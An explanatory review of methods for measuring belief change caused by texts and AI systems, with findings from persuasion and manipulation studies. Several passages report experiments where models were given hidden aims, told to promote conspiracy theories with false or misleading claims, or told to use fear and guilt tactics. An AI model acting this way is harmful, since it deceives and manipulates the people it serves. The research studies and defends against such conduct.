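A text should have a higher persuasion score if the model gives the text's answer than if it keeps its original answer. In the 6.9-billion-parameter version of Pythia, this difference was statistically significant for 59% of open questions, such as "What is the capital of Slovenia?", but for only 34% of yes-or-no questions. This is disappointing because yes-or-no questions come closest to asking for a credence. Du and colleagues suspect that particular words influence the model's answers, for example that it tends to answer "No" when a text contains "not".

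Another possible cause is that they looked only at the first token of the answer, which is a word or part of a word, and included every token in the model's vocabulary in the calculation. Suppose the model gives 49% to "Yes", 49% to "No" and 2% to "It" before the article, and 25%, 25% and 50% afterwards. The odds of yes against no haven't changed, but the KL divergence is 1.8 bits because the model has become more likely to answer in a full sentence. *DYNAMICQA* (2024) criticises the reliance on the first token and proposes a score designed to ignore such changes in wording. For a yes-or-no claim, the researcher can rescale the probabilities of "yes" and "no" so that they add up to 100%.

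Other results were closer to expectations. In every model, texts that mentioned the name in the question scored higher than texts that didn't for at least 95% of open questions and 83% of yes-or-no questions. Adding "Definitely" raised the score for most yes-or-no questions but few open ones. Real names were less susceptible than invented ones on 73 of the 122 topics with open questions and 61 with yes-or-no questions. Names that appeared more often near their answers in the training data tended to be less susceptible, but the correlation was weak (−0.23).

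### Movement towards a chosen answer

Like any KL divergence, the persuasion score doesn't show which answer the text moved the model towards, and it treats every answer as equally different from every other. *How Persuasive is Your Context?* (Nguyen, Du and colleagues, 2025) proposes a targeted persuasion score to fix both problems. The researcher chooses a target answer and sets how far apart each pair of answers is. The Wasserstein distance is the least total movement, counted as probability times distance, that turns the model's probabilities into the target. The score is this Wasserstein distance without the text minus the distance with it, so it is positive if the text moved the model towards the target.

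Suppose a model rates a film from 0 to 9, and the target is 9. Before reading a review, it assigns a probability of 82% to a rating of 3 and 2% to each of the others. The table shows three reviews that each move the 82% to a different rating. Probability moved from one rating to another is weighted by the difference between the two ratings divided by 9.

| Rating that gets 82% after the review | KL divergence, bits | Targeted persuasion score |
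|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.3 | +0.09 |
| 9 | 4.3 | +0.53 |
| 0 | 4.3 | −0.27 |

The KL divergence is the same each time because the formula doesn't account for 4 being closer to 3 than 9 is. The targeted score isn't in bits, though. In its simplest version, where all wrong answers count as equally wrong, it is the change in the target's probability, or 0.30 for a move from 50% to 80%. For a yes-or-no claim, the signed log-odds shift is already in bits and shows the direction. The targeted score is more useful when the answers have an order, such as the number of weeks a bridge will be closed.

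Nguyen and colleagues used the score to study how a model combines conflicting texts. For each of 1,000 films, they gave models from the Qwen-2.5 family nine positive reviews and one negative one, and varied the position of the negative review. It lowered the score most when it came first or last. This pattern didn't appear in the ratings the models gave, because probabilities can change a lot without changing which rating is most likely. This is a good reason to record probabilities even when users care only about the final answer.

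The score needs a finite list of answers, so it doesn't apply directly to free text. The experiments also relied on the first token, as the earlier study did.

### Asking a model to state a probability

When a provider doesn't let outsiders read a model's probabilities, the researcher has to ask the model to state a probability. The result then depends on how she presents the text and how she asks. *Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) measured both effects in 15 model set-ups. Each item had a description of a situation, a statement about it, and one new sentence that human writers wrote to make the statement more or less likely. The model gave the statement's probability with and without the new sentence, in separate calls.

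In every set-up, the probability moved in the right direction on average, by 16 to 29 points. Jhang then replaced the words introducing the new sentence, "Here is something else you learned", with "Someone said that". This reduced the average movement in 14 set-ups, and the reduction was statistically significant in 13. The table gives the results for three models. The last two columns show the share of answers that were at most 5% or at least 95%.

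| Model | Movement, "you learned" | Movement, "someone said" | Movement with five estimates | Extreme answers, one estimate | Extreme answers, five estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 18.6 | 16.6 | 10.7 | 29.6% | 4.3% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 20.0 | 15.2 | 6.3 | 42.0% | 4.9% |
| gpt-6.1-sol | 25.3 | 19.9 | 22.8 | 25.2% | 14.4% |

A smaller movement after hearsay is sensible, since hearsay is weaker evidence. But the hearsay wording also raised the share of answers that moved in the wrong direction, from 16% to 22% in OLMo-2, which is harder to justify.

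The columns for five estimates show the weighted average of five probabilities that the model gave, along with a weight for each. Averaging removed most of the extreme answers, which cause trouble in log-odds, from the two smaller models, but it also cut the average movement by 43% in Qwen3 and 68% in OLMo-2. Jhang doesn't say which method gives the right amount of movement, because the data record only the direction in which each sentence should move a reader. A researcher can therefore compare two articles with either method, but should use the same method for both.

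### Where people start and how far they move

A simulated reader is a language model that answers in place of a person. Researchers usually make one by describing the person in the prompt and asking the model to reply as that person would. Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, tested how well this works for individual people. They asked 391 people in Britain how much they agreed with statements on universal basic income, penalty shootouts and weight-loss drugs. The participants read three Reddit comments on each topic and answered again on the same five-point scale. Six language models then answered as each participant, given that person's demographic details, personality scores, familiarity with the topic and first answer.

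Five of the six models showed no statistically significant bias, but they made large errors about individuals. GPT-5-Mini's average answer was within 0.01 steps of the human average, while its prediction for a particular person was off by 0.82 steps. The most accurate model, Gemini-3-Flash-Preview, was off by 0.64 steps. Such errors can cancel out in an average rating, but they would still distort an average KL divergence.

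The models did much worse when they had to guess people's first answers from demographic and personality details. All six guessed too few extreme answers, and their predictions of the final answers then failed too. When the models had the real first answers, removing those details made no consistent difference. In a study that measures belief change in bits, a wrong starting belief would make the measured change wrong as well. A simulated resident who starts at 50% has 1 bit of uncertainty to lose, while a real resident who starts at 94% has only about a third of a bit.

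Pohl and colleagues warn that the problem can grow in simulations with several rounds, because each round starts from the previous round's simulated beliefs. They call this simulation drift. A researcher can limit it by starting each round from people's actual answers, but then needs people in every round.

The models also made many small changes to their answers, while the participants often kept their first answer. When the participants did change it, they tended to change it by more than the models did.

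Moore and colleagues found a similar split among people by asking for a rating after every message. Their platform, PersuasionTrace, had GPT-5 argue against each person's initial position, usually over four messages. Of the 84 people whose ratings they sorted into groups, 44 moved only about 4 points out of 100 toward GPT-5's position. The other 40 moved about 44 points, mostly early in the conversation, and then drifted part of the way back. The overall average of 23 points is therefore not typical of either group. Moore and colleagues caution that the grouping depended largely on total movement, so establishing finer differences in timing would take more data.

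The platform collected 255 conversations. Some people discussed a set statement, some discussed a decision of their own, such as whether to leave a job, and some spoke aloud instead of typing. All three formats changed people's beliefs more than a control conversation on another subject, although the control group had only nine people. In a group of 32, messages that appealed to authority were associated with smaller changes in belief. Moore and colleagues treat this result as exploratory because they didn't assign the style of argument at random.

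### Building a reader that updates

Plainly prompted simulated readers failed an easy test by Moore and colleagues. One persuader was GPT-5, and the other just repeated a sentence saying that the statement was true, or that it was false, without giving any evidence. The readers moved further in response to the repetition than to GPT-5's arguments, by 0.076 on a scale from 0 to 1. One reader went from 0.03 to 0.92 after the repetition but hardly moved when GPT-5 argued the same side. If these values are read as credences, the change after the repetition would be a shift of 8.7 bits.

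Their alternative tracks beliefs outside the language model in a Bayesian network, which is a set of claims, each with a probability, and links showing how the claims depend on one another. For the claim "Social media are making people stupid", a related claim might be that short videos reduce attention span. The 27 networks had between three and four related claims on average.

A language model splits each of the persuader's messages into separate arguments and judges which claims each argument affects, in which direction and how strongly. A fixed rule then determines how far to raise or lower the probabilities in the network. Finally, a language model writes the reader's reply to fit the new probabilities.

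The repetition moved this reader 0.069 less than GPT-5 did. This reader was also more even-handed than the plain one. When Moore and colleagues compared arguments for and against the same statement from matching starting points, its movement differed by 0.077 between the two sides, compared with 0.154 for the plain reader. A third reader, which had the network described in its prompt but no rule for updating it, did worse than the plain reader on both tests. The improvement therefore seems to come from the rule and not from information about which beliefs are related.

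Another approach is to make the language model follow an equation. Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, tried this with evidence from historical trials at the Old Bailey, London's criminal court. One of their equations, by the economist David Grether, is simple in log-odds:

log-odds after = α × log-odds before + β × weight of evidence

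When α and β both equal 1, this is Bayes' rule. Someone with β below 1 underreacts to evidence, and someone with α below 1 gives too little weight to her earlier belief. Suppose a resident whose belief is at 80%, or 2 bits, reads an article worth 2 bits. Under Bayes' rule, she moves to 4 bits, or 94%. With β at 0.5, she reaches only 3 bits, or 89%.

Large models could approximate such equations from a prompt, but small ones couldn't. Training small models to follow the equations reduced their errors by 26.5% on settings outside the training data. The experiment shows that models can imitate a chosen kind of reader, but a researcher would still have to use people's answers to estimate which values of α and β describe the residents.

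Soós and colleagues had a different problem, because their simulated readers of science news answered questions too well. A model asked to answer like a student got far more questions right than students did and never answered that it did not know. They therefore made the model read the article, write a short memory of it, and answer from that memory alone. They also added the "I do not know" option that human readers had, and simulated five types of reader in the proportions found among the students. The model gave a probability for each option, and they used those probabilities to draw an answer at random.

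They tuned the reader to minimise the KL divergence between the students' and the model's shares of right, wrong and "I do not know" answers. The table shows how the fit changed as they added each part. The second column compares totals over all questions, and the third compares answers question by question.

| Version | KL divergence, totals | KL divergence, by question | Correlation with human KnowledgeGain |
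|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answers | 4.953 | 5.099 | −0.06 |
| + types of reader | 4.897 | 4.975 | −0.04 |
| + short memory | 4.613 | 4.183 | 0.07 |
| + "I do not know" | 0.381 | 3.653 | 0.27 |
| + stated probabilities | 0.023 | 1.934 | 0.26 |

The simulated reader's total scores almost match people's, but its results on individual questions are far off. For example, suppose 90% of people get one question right and 10% get another right, while the simulated reader gets each right half of the time. The average totals match exactly, but the KL divergence for each question is 0.53 bits. This makes the simulated reader less useful to an editor who wants to know which paragraph readers misunderstood, because that depends on the answers to individual questions.

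### Comparing predictions with people

In the best-known result for the Bayesian-network reader, Moore and colleagues had GPT-5.4 read 50 conversations from each kind of reader, along with the reader's changing beliefs, and rate how human each reader seemed from 0 to 100. The Bayesian-network reader scored 81.3, real people scored 80.0, and the two other simulated readers scored about 64.

The score shows that the network's changes look plausible to a language model, but it can't show that they are right, because the judge rated real people no higher than the imitation. The judge is also from the same model family as GPT-5.4 mini, which wrote the simulated reader's replies, so it may favour the style of those replies.

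A more demanding test compared simulated outcomes with those of people who had started with similar beliefs. The average error was 0.143 for the Bayesian-network reader, 0.145 for each of the other simulated readers, and 0.151 for predicting one person's outcome from another's. The Bayesian-network reader had seemed much more human than the others, but it was only slightly better at predicting what people did. Moore and colleagues call the result a pilot signal, which is fair given the tiny gaps and data from 76 people and a single statement.

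*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest comparison of language models with human readers. 1,035 people asked GPT-4o for everyday advice. In some conversations GPT-4o had a hidden aim, such as making the user more dependent on it. Before and after the conversation, people rated statements such as "AI can provide emotional or mental health support" from 0 to 100. Four language models then read each conversation and the person's first rating, and predicted the second.

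The predicted changes had correlations of 0.38 to 0.46 with the real ones. (*Measuring Models' Manipulation*, a summary by the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives 0.436 for GPT-4o, which is a rank correlation. The ordinary correlation was 0.460.) Adding people's demographic details and personality scores didn't consistently help. The last row of the table, added here for comparison, is the average size of the real changes, which is also the average error of predicting that nobody will change.

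| Prediction by | Correlation with real change | Average error, points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 14.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.44 | 16.6 |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 0.41 | 15.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.38 | 15.6 |
| Always "no change" | none | about 15.7 |

Only GPT-4o had a clearly lower average error than the assumption that nobody's rating changed, and only by about 1.4 points. The correlations are real, but part of them may come from the first rating rather than the conversation. Someone who starts at 95 has much more room to fall than to rise, so a model could predict some changes correctly without using the conversation at all. Comparing the models with a formula that uses only the first rating would test this. All four models are also old, although Pohl and colleagues found that newer models aren't always better at this task.

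Shen and colleagues also tested existing methods for detecting manipulation, using GPT-4o to score every conversation. For eight of the nine measures, the correlation between the score and the size of people's belief change was between -0.05 and 0.05. The ninth, a rating of overall persuasiveness, had a correlation of 0.137. Shen and colleagues note that these methods may still be good at finding manipulative language, their intended purpose. A manipulative message has little effect on someone who recognizes the manipulation or already agrees. The detectors also didn't have the first rating as input, so their poor results don't prove that the four models interpreted the conversations better.

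### When a simulated reader is good enough

A simulated reader can be wrong about the size of every effect and still be useful for choosing between texts. If it overstates the log-odds shift of every article by half a bit, it still puts the articles in the right order. Soós and colleagues used their simulated reader to filter articles during development. It predicted normalised gains of 0.38 for the tuned generator and 0.33 for the other, which were about half the human figures of 0.78 and 0.72 but in the same order.

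That is one correct comparison between two generators. On individual topics, the simulated and human gains were only weakly correlated, and Soós and colleagues say their simulated reader can't replace human tests. Pohl and colleagues found almost no relation between models' and participants' rankings of how convincing the Reddit comments were.

The ranking can also depend on which simulated reader the researcher picks. Moore and colleagues compared five leading language models and the one-sentence repetition as persuaders. The repetition came second with the plain reader, first with the reader that had the network in its prompt, and last with the Bayesian-network reader. A company that used either of the first two readers to train a persuasive system could reward it for repeating itself.

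Simulated readers are therefore suitable for pilot work, where a mistake does little harm. Researchers can use them to find out that a question is ambiguous, or that an article never states when the bridge will close. They can also use them to narrow 200 drafts to 20 before a study with people, if someone has already checked the simulated readers' ranking on texts and readers of the same kind.

One way to test the simulated reader is to take the ten drafts with the largest simulated shifts and ten others chosen at random, then randomly assign people to read one of the 20 drafts or a control text. If the top ten don't produce a larger average log-odds shift than the random ten, the simulated reader did no better than random selection. If individual shifts have a standard deviation of 2 bits, detecting an advantage of 0.3 bits takes about 1,400 readers, not counting the control group, and more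 if drafts within each set differ in their effects.

The researcher should check the simulated readers against people whose answers she didn't use for tuning, and start the simulated readers from these people's actual credences. The texts should include one that merely repeats the claim. She should also compare the simulated reader with two simple predictions: that nobody's credence changes, and that the change depends only on the starting credence. If she plans to report KL divergence, the simulated reader must reproduce not only the average shift but also how many people don't change their credence and how far the others move.

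A researcher can't make up for a failed check with more simulated readers, because averaging doesn't remove an error they all share. She also has to repeat the check when the provider replaces the model, because the new one may respond differently to the same article.

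## Telling whether the reader was informed or misled

The bridge article would have moved the resident's log-odds by the same 2 bits if an AI system had invented the closure and she had believed it. Her entropy reduction and KL divergence would also have been the same, because all three formulas use only her credences before and after reading. To tell whether a text informed or misled her, a researcher also needs information such as whether the claim is true, how strong the evidence was, or how the text persuaded her.

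### Right and wrong answers from the same model

If the truth is known, the researcher can use the log score gain, which is positive when a reader moves towards the truth. Few experiments have recorded people's credences before and after they consulted an AI on questions with known answers. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) did so with 192 people in *Confirmation bias*. Each person answered four two-choice questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. For each question, they gave a credence, talked with a language model, and gave a credence again. The model had correctly answered exactly three of each person's four questions when the researchers asked it directly. Participants knew only that it was right most of the time.

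Recchia and colleagues set answers below 1% to 1% and answers above 99% to 99%. On average, people's log-odds moved towards the model's answer by 1.51 natural-log units when that answer was right and 0.80 when it was wrong. Dividing by ln 2 gives 2.2 and 1.2 bits. Right answers therefore shifted people's beliefs more, but wrong answers also shifted them considerably.

The wrong answers look worse when measured by the log score. Suppose a reader starts at 50%. A shift of 2.2 bits towards a right answer takes her to 82% and raises her score by 0.71 bits. A shift of 1.2 bits towards a wrong answer leaves her with 31% credence in the right one and lowers her score by 0.69 bits. So although a wrong answer moved people only about half as far as a right one, it would reduce this reader's accuracy by almost as much as a right one would increase it. With three right answers for every wrong one, she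 gains 0.36 bits per question on average. If the model were right only half of the time and she responded in the same way, she would gain almost nothing.

The experiment had no group that answered twice without AI, so some of the change in participants' beliefs may have come from thinking longer about the question. The model was an early version of GPT-3.5, and people may respond differently to current models. In 20 of the 72 cases where participants chose the right answer although the model had earlier picked the wrong one, the model had argued for the right answer during the conversation. The 1.2 bits therefore probably understate how far people follow a model that keeps defending an error.

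Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers. They moved 1.5 bits towards the model's own answer, compared with 2.3 bits for the others. Reading the arguments for both sides made them more accurate when the model was wrong, but not overall. Checking the answers online wasn't a reliable safeguard either. In a second study, participants who researched a model's answers became more confident in them even when the answers were wrong.

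### The same AI on both sides

The model's errors in that experiment were accidental, but Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, instructed AI models to mislead people. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and an AI was randomly assigned to argue for or against it. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories false and 2% true, so people who came to believe their theory more had nearly always moved away from the truth.

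The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards. Belief started at about 55 on a scale from 0 to 100. It rose by 13.6 points when the AI argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it. Treating these averages as one reader's credences gives log-odds shifts of +0.84 and −0.70 bits. If the theory is false, the log score falls by 0.52 bits in the first case and rises by 0.34 in the second, so conversations that were about equally persuasive had opposite effects on accuracy.

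Both groups had a persuasive conversation, and there was no control group. Random assignment shows that the AI caused the 25.7-point gap between the two groups, but attributing about half of it to each side relies on earlier studies, in which people who discussed an unrelated topic hardly changed their beliefs.

Asking participants whether they had learned something wouldn't have identified the misleading conversations. In the first two experiments, participants rated the AI higher for new information and argument quality when it promoted the theory. Across all four experiments, however, they rated it slightly better overall when it argued against the theory, among conversations in which it followed its instructions.

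In the third experiment, Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The table compares this experiment with the first two.

| Version of GPT-4o | False claims when promoting the theory | Change in belief when promoting | Change in belief when arguing against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | 26.5% | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard | 22.8% | +11.9 | −12.9 |
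| Told to be accurate | 5.9% | +4.6 | −11.0 |

The instruction cut the misleading effect by more than half but barely changed the AI's ability to argue against theories. One reason is that the AI no longer promoted the theory in about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to, and often argued against it instead. When it did promote the theory, it still had 64% of the standard model's effect.

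Costello and colleagues use the term "paltering" for misleading people with true statements. Even in the quarter of conversations where the standard model's claims were most accurate, belief in the theory rose by 11.5 points. Counting the false sentences in a text is therefore a poor way to decide whether it misled anyone.

After the misleading conversations, another AI conversation rebutted the false claims. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. One participant's credence that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour went from 49% to 99% and then to 10%. The two changes are log-odds shifts of +6.7 and −9.8 bits.

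Belief fell below its starting point after the correction, so the correction must have done more than cancel the false claims. The bits that disappeared therefore can't all be attributed to those claims. Giving the same correction to people who hadn't heard the false claims would show how much it persuades by itself. The correction also came immediately and told people that the AI had misled them, whereas readers of a false newspaper article may get a correction weeks later or never.

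### How far the evidence should have moved her

The log score gain can reward luck. Suppose a resident goes from 50% to 80% because of a baseless rumour, and the bridge happens to close. She gains 0.68 bits. Her neighbour makes the same move after reading a reliable newspaper that is wrong for once, and loses 1.32 bits. To judge how well each of them responded to the evidence, we can compare their shift with the shift that the evidence justified:

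excess shift = log-odds shift − log₂ of the Bayes factor

Suppose the newspaper reports 80% of real closures and also reports a closure in 20% of cases where none is planned. The Bayes factor is 4, which justifies a shift of 2 bits. The neighbour's excess shift is therefore zero, even though the article was wrong. Now suppose a website uses AI to publish a closure story about every bridge in the county. It would publish the story whether or not the Mill Street Bridge will close, so the Bayes factor is 1. A reader whose belief shifts by 2 bits has an excess shift of 2 bits, even if the bridge does close.

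The Bayes factor of a real article is much harder to determine. Nobody knows how often these 300 words would appear if a closure were planned and how often if it weren't. The researcher could use the track record of similar articles instead, but the result would depend on whether she counted everything in that newspaper, all AI-written local news, or only articles that cite council minutes.

She also has to decide whose knowledge to judge the change in belief against. If the website copies the newspaper's name and design, a resident may have good reason to trust it. The resident's 2-bit change is then reasonable given what she knew, but 2 bits too large given how the website works. Judging the change against what the resident knew shows whether she made a mistake, while judging it against how the website works shows how far the source misled her.

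Selective quotation creates another problem, because the evidence depends on what the writer left out. Suppose ten engineers independently assess whether the bridge needs to close, and each is right two times in three. Three say it does and seven say it doesn't, but an article quotes only the three, accurately.

| What the reader takes into account | Justified shift towards closure, in bits |
|---|---|
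| Three assessments, as if there were no others | +3.0 |
| The writer had ten and chose three that favoured closure | +0.5 |
| All ten assessments | −4.0 |

The middle row uses the chance that at least three of ten engineers would recommend closure, which is 99.7% if the bridge needs to close and 70% if it doesn't. Each quotation in the article is true, but a reader who takes them at face value moves 3 bits in the wrong direction. Someone with access to all ten assessments could measure this shift, but a fact-checker who looked only at the quotations would find nothing wrong.

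Researchers can avoid these difficulties by replacing the article with a signal whose reliability they control. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2023), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, gave 500 people signals of 16 strengths about which of two equally likely possibilities was true. People reacted too much to weak signals and too little to strong ones, with the switch at signals that justify a credence of about 64%, or 0.8 bits of evidence.

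Augenblick and colleagues explain this as uncertainty about how strong a signal is, which pulls people's judgements towards a middling strength. Their equation for the average response is

perceived strength = 0.88 × (actual strength)^0.76

with both strengths in natural-log odds. The table converts some values to bits.

| Justified shift, bits | Predicted shift, bits | Credence justified from 50% | Credence predicted |
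|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.17 | 51.7% | 52.9% |
| 0.5 | 0.57 | 58.6% | 59.7% |
| 2 | 1.63 | 80.0% | 75.5% |
| 4 | 2.76 | 94.1% | 87.1% |

An AI system can easily fill a text with weak points. Twenty independent points that each justify a shift of 0.1 bits together justify 2 bits, but a reader who responded to each one as the equation predicts would move 3.3 bits. Augenblick and colleagues also found that people pay too little attention to how many signals they receive, which would reduce the total shift. Their signals were abstract, so the equation may not hold for prose.

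An excess shift doesn't prove that a writer misled anyone, since honest but weak evidence can cause one too. It is fairer to compare the shift with the one produced by a plain, honest text containing evidence of the same strength.

### Changing one's mind without becoming surer

Even without a Bayes factor, a researcher can check whether readers' beliefs change too much over time. Augenblick and Rabin (2019) test this in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* with an equality like the one between average KL divergence and average entropy reduction. They measure movement as the sum of squared changes in credence, and the uncertainty of a credence p as p(1 − p). For a reader who follows Bayes' rule, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty, whatever kind of information she receives.

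For example, the neighbour was 80% sure of a closure before she opened the newspaper. She had an 80% chance of moving to 95% and a 20% chance of moving to 20%, so her expected movement is 0.8 × 0.15² + 0.2 × 0.6² = 0.09. Her uncertainty falls from 0.16 to an average of 0.07, which is also a change of 0.09.

Now suppose the resident reads a series of conflicting articles and finally sees the bridge close.

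| Change in credence | Squared movement | Fall in p(1 − p) | KL divergence, bits | Entropy reduction, bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 80% | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| 80% to 40% | 0.16 | −0.08 | 0.55 | −0.25 |
| 40% to 70% | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| 70% to 100% | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.88 |
| Total | 0.43 | 0.25 | 1.61 | 1.00 |

On both scales, the resident's beliefs moved more than her uncertainty fell. This doesn't show that she made a mistake, because the equality holds only on average. Even a rational reader sometimes encounters misleading evidence and has to change her mind. Augenblick and Rabin prove that a rational reader who starts at 50% has less than a 5% chance of a total movement above 2.07. To reach that, the resident's credence would have to swing by 40 points about 13 times. A single series can never show that a reader's beliefs moved too little, however small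 the changes.

The test is more useful for groups. Augenblick and Rabin applied it to 3,408 volunteer forecasters, who gave 593,218 probabilities for 291 geopolitical events. The forecasters' beliefs moved 1.2 times as much as their uncertainty fell. In *How Much Can I Make?* (Brown and Chan, 2025), the ratio was 5.18 among 2,456 Americans who estimated the best wage offer they might receive.

Random errors in people's answers can produce the same pattern. Errors with a standard deviation of 10 points add 0.02 to the average gap between movement and the fall in uncertainty, which is more than the forecasters' gap of 0.0137 per change. Augenblick and Rabin calculate that, to explain this gap, the forecasters' errors would need a standard deviation of 13 points when their credence was 50%, which they consider implausible. Researchers could check the size of the errors by repeating questions,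 as they do to measure the noise floor. Brown and Chan calculate that errors could explain their whole result only if respondents misplaced a total of 116 percentage points across six wage ranges, which is unlikely.

People can also fail the test because they started with a wrong belief, even if they respond correctly to what they learn. In Brown and Chan's example, people put the chance of something at 70% when it is really 50%, and then learn the answer. Their average movement is 0.29, but their uncertainty falls by only 0.21.

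The test works poorly for most persuasion experiments. For a single change in belief from q to p, movement minus the fall in uncertainty equals (2q − 1)(q − p), which is zero whenever q is 50%. A text that moves every reader from 50% to 80% therefore passes the test even if its claims are all made up.

When readers start elsewhere, a group can fail the test just because the experimenter gave everyone the same text. If every neighbour starts at 80% and reads the article denying the closure, each correctly moves to 20%. The average movement is 0.36, but the average fall in uncertainty is zero. A propagandist's choice of texts could cause the same failure, and the test can't distinguish that cause from careless reading.

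### Reasons, flattery and deception

A text could move a reader 2 bits towards the truth by explaining the council's plan or by telling her that only a fool would doubt the closure. The measurement in bits doesn't distinguish between the two. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) separates rational persuasion, which gives people facts and reasons they can examine, from manipulation, which bypasses or weakens their ability to reason. Manipulation includes exploiting people's biases and misrepresenting information. Deception is a special case of manipulation that deliberately causes false beliefs.

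In the experiments, 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India either talked with Google's Gemini 3 Pro or read one-sided information cards. The model had a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy. The researchers told one version to use manipulative tactics, including appeals to fear and guilt. They gave the other version the same goal but told it not to deceive.

In conversations about public policy, manipulative tactics appeared in 30.3% of the first version's replies and 8.8% of the second's. Both versions changed beliefs more than the cards did, with no significant difference between them. Results in other areas were mixed. The manipulative instructions strengthened the existing views of more people on investments and reversed the views of more people on health supplements.

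Individual tactics also had no consistent relation to belief change. Appeals to fear and guilt were correlated with less change, and attacks on other groups with more. Counting manipulative phrases therefore can't replace measuring beliefs, nor can measuring beliefs replace counting the phrases. The correlations don't show what the tactics caused, since the model may have appealed to guilt when it was already failing to persuade someone.

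There is a good case for including manipulation in the measure. If a company trained a model to maximize bits of belief change, the model would get the same reward for frightening people as for giving them good reasons. Akbulut and colleagues also argue that attempted manipulation wrongs a person even when it fails, but a failed attempt may score zero bits.

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) identifies four elements that definitions of manipulation draw on: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. Each is hard to measure. A system may have an incentive to influence people without acting on it. Researchers don't agree on how to establish an AI system's intent. People may be unaware of covert influence, and asking them about it may prompt them to say it happened. Harm depends on how someone would have fared without the influence, and some covert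 influence may benefit them.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that trying to remove manipulation could also make AI systems less useful, for example in education. A teacher who uses a frightening example may be helping students understand a real danger.

A combined score would also require deducting bits for manipulation, and nobody knows how many to deduct for, say, an appeal to guilt. It's better to report the tactics separately, so that a reader of the study can see when two texts each changed people's beliefs by 2 bits but one used false urgency to do it.

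Another approach is to reveal the AI's tactics to the reader and see how much of the effect remains. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, had 488 people ask advice from an AI that had a harmful hidden aim. Some used an interface that identified manipulative tactics and hidden incentives during the conversation. Their beliefs moved 78% less towards the AI's aim than the beliefs of people without it.

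This is good evidence that most of the effect depended on people not knowing what the AI was doing. It doesn't show that people could tell bad arguments from good ones, because the warnings may have made them distrust everything the AI wrote. To find out, researchers could add similar warnings to conversations with an honest adviser. If people then rejected good advice just as often, the bits lost after a warning would measure general distrust, not manipulation.

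### When belief and behaviour part ways

A text can change what people do without changing what they believe. If a resident is already certain that the bridge will close, an article may get her to write to the council while changing her belief in the closure by zero bits.

The experiments in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* suggest that this happens often. Talking with an AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other. The increase in signing came mostly from people who already supported the cause, while attitudes changed mostly among those who didn't.

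The lack of correlation between effects on attitudes and on behaviour is weaker evidence. For support and signing, the correlation was 0.05 across 15 conditions in the first experiment and 0.18 across eight strategies in the second. With so few conditions, the true correlation could still be moderate, perhaps 0.5 in the first experiment and higher in the second. The results for individual strategies are more informative. Giving people information about the issue was among the best ways to change attitudes but raised signing the least, by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a mixture of all the strategies.

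Effects on belief and behaviour don't always differ in this way. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiment with professional canvassers, AI's advantage extended to charitable donations. Researchers interested in behaviour should therefore measure it directly instead of inferring it from belief.

Costello and colleagues found a gap between what people came to believe and what they were willing to say publicly. In their fourth experiment, participants wrote a social media post about their conspiracy theory before and after the conversation, and rated how likely they were to share it. When the AI argued against the theory, the share who would post in favour of it fell by 23.9 points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22.2.

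Misleading conversations had a much smaller effect on posting. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief in the theories by 23.2 points, but the share of people who would post in favour rose by only 8.8 points, which could be due to chance. The posts were never published, and people may behave differently on a real account. If the result holds on real accounts, a false text could change many readers' beliefs by many bits and still spread slowly, because few of them would repeat it.
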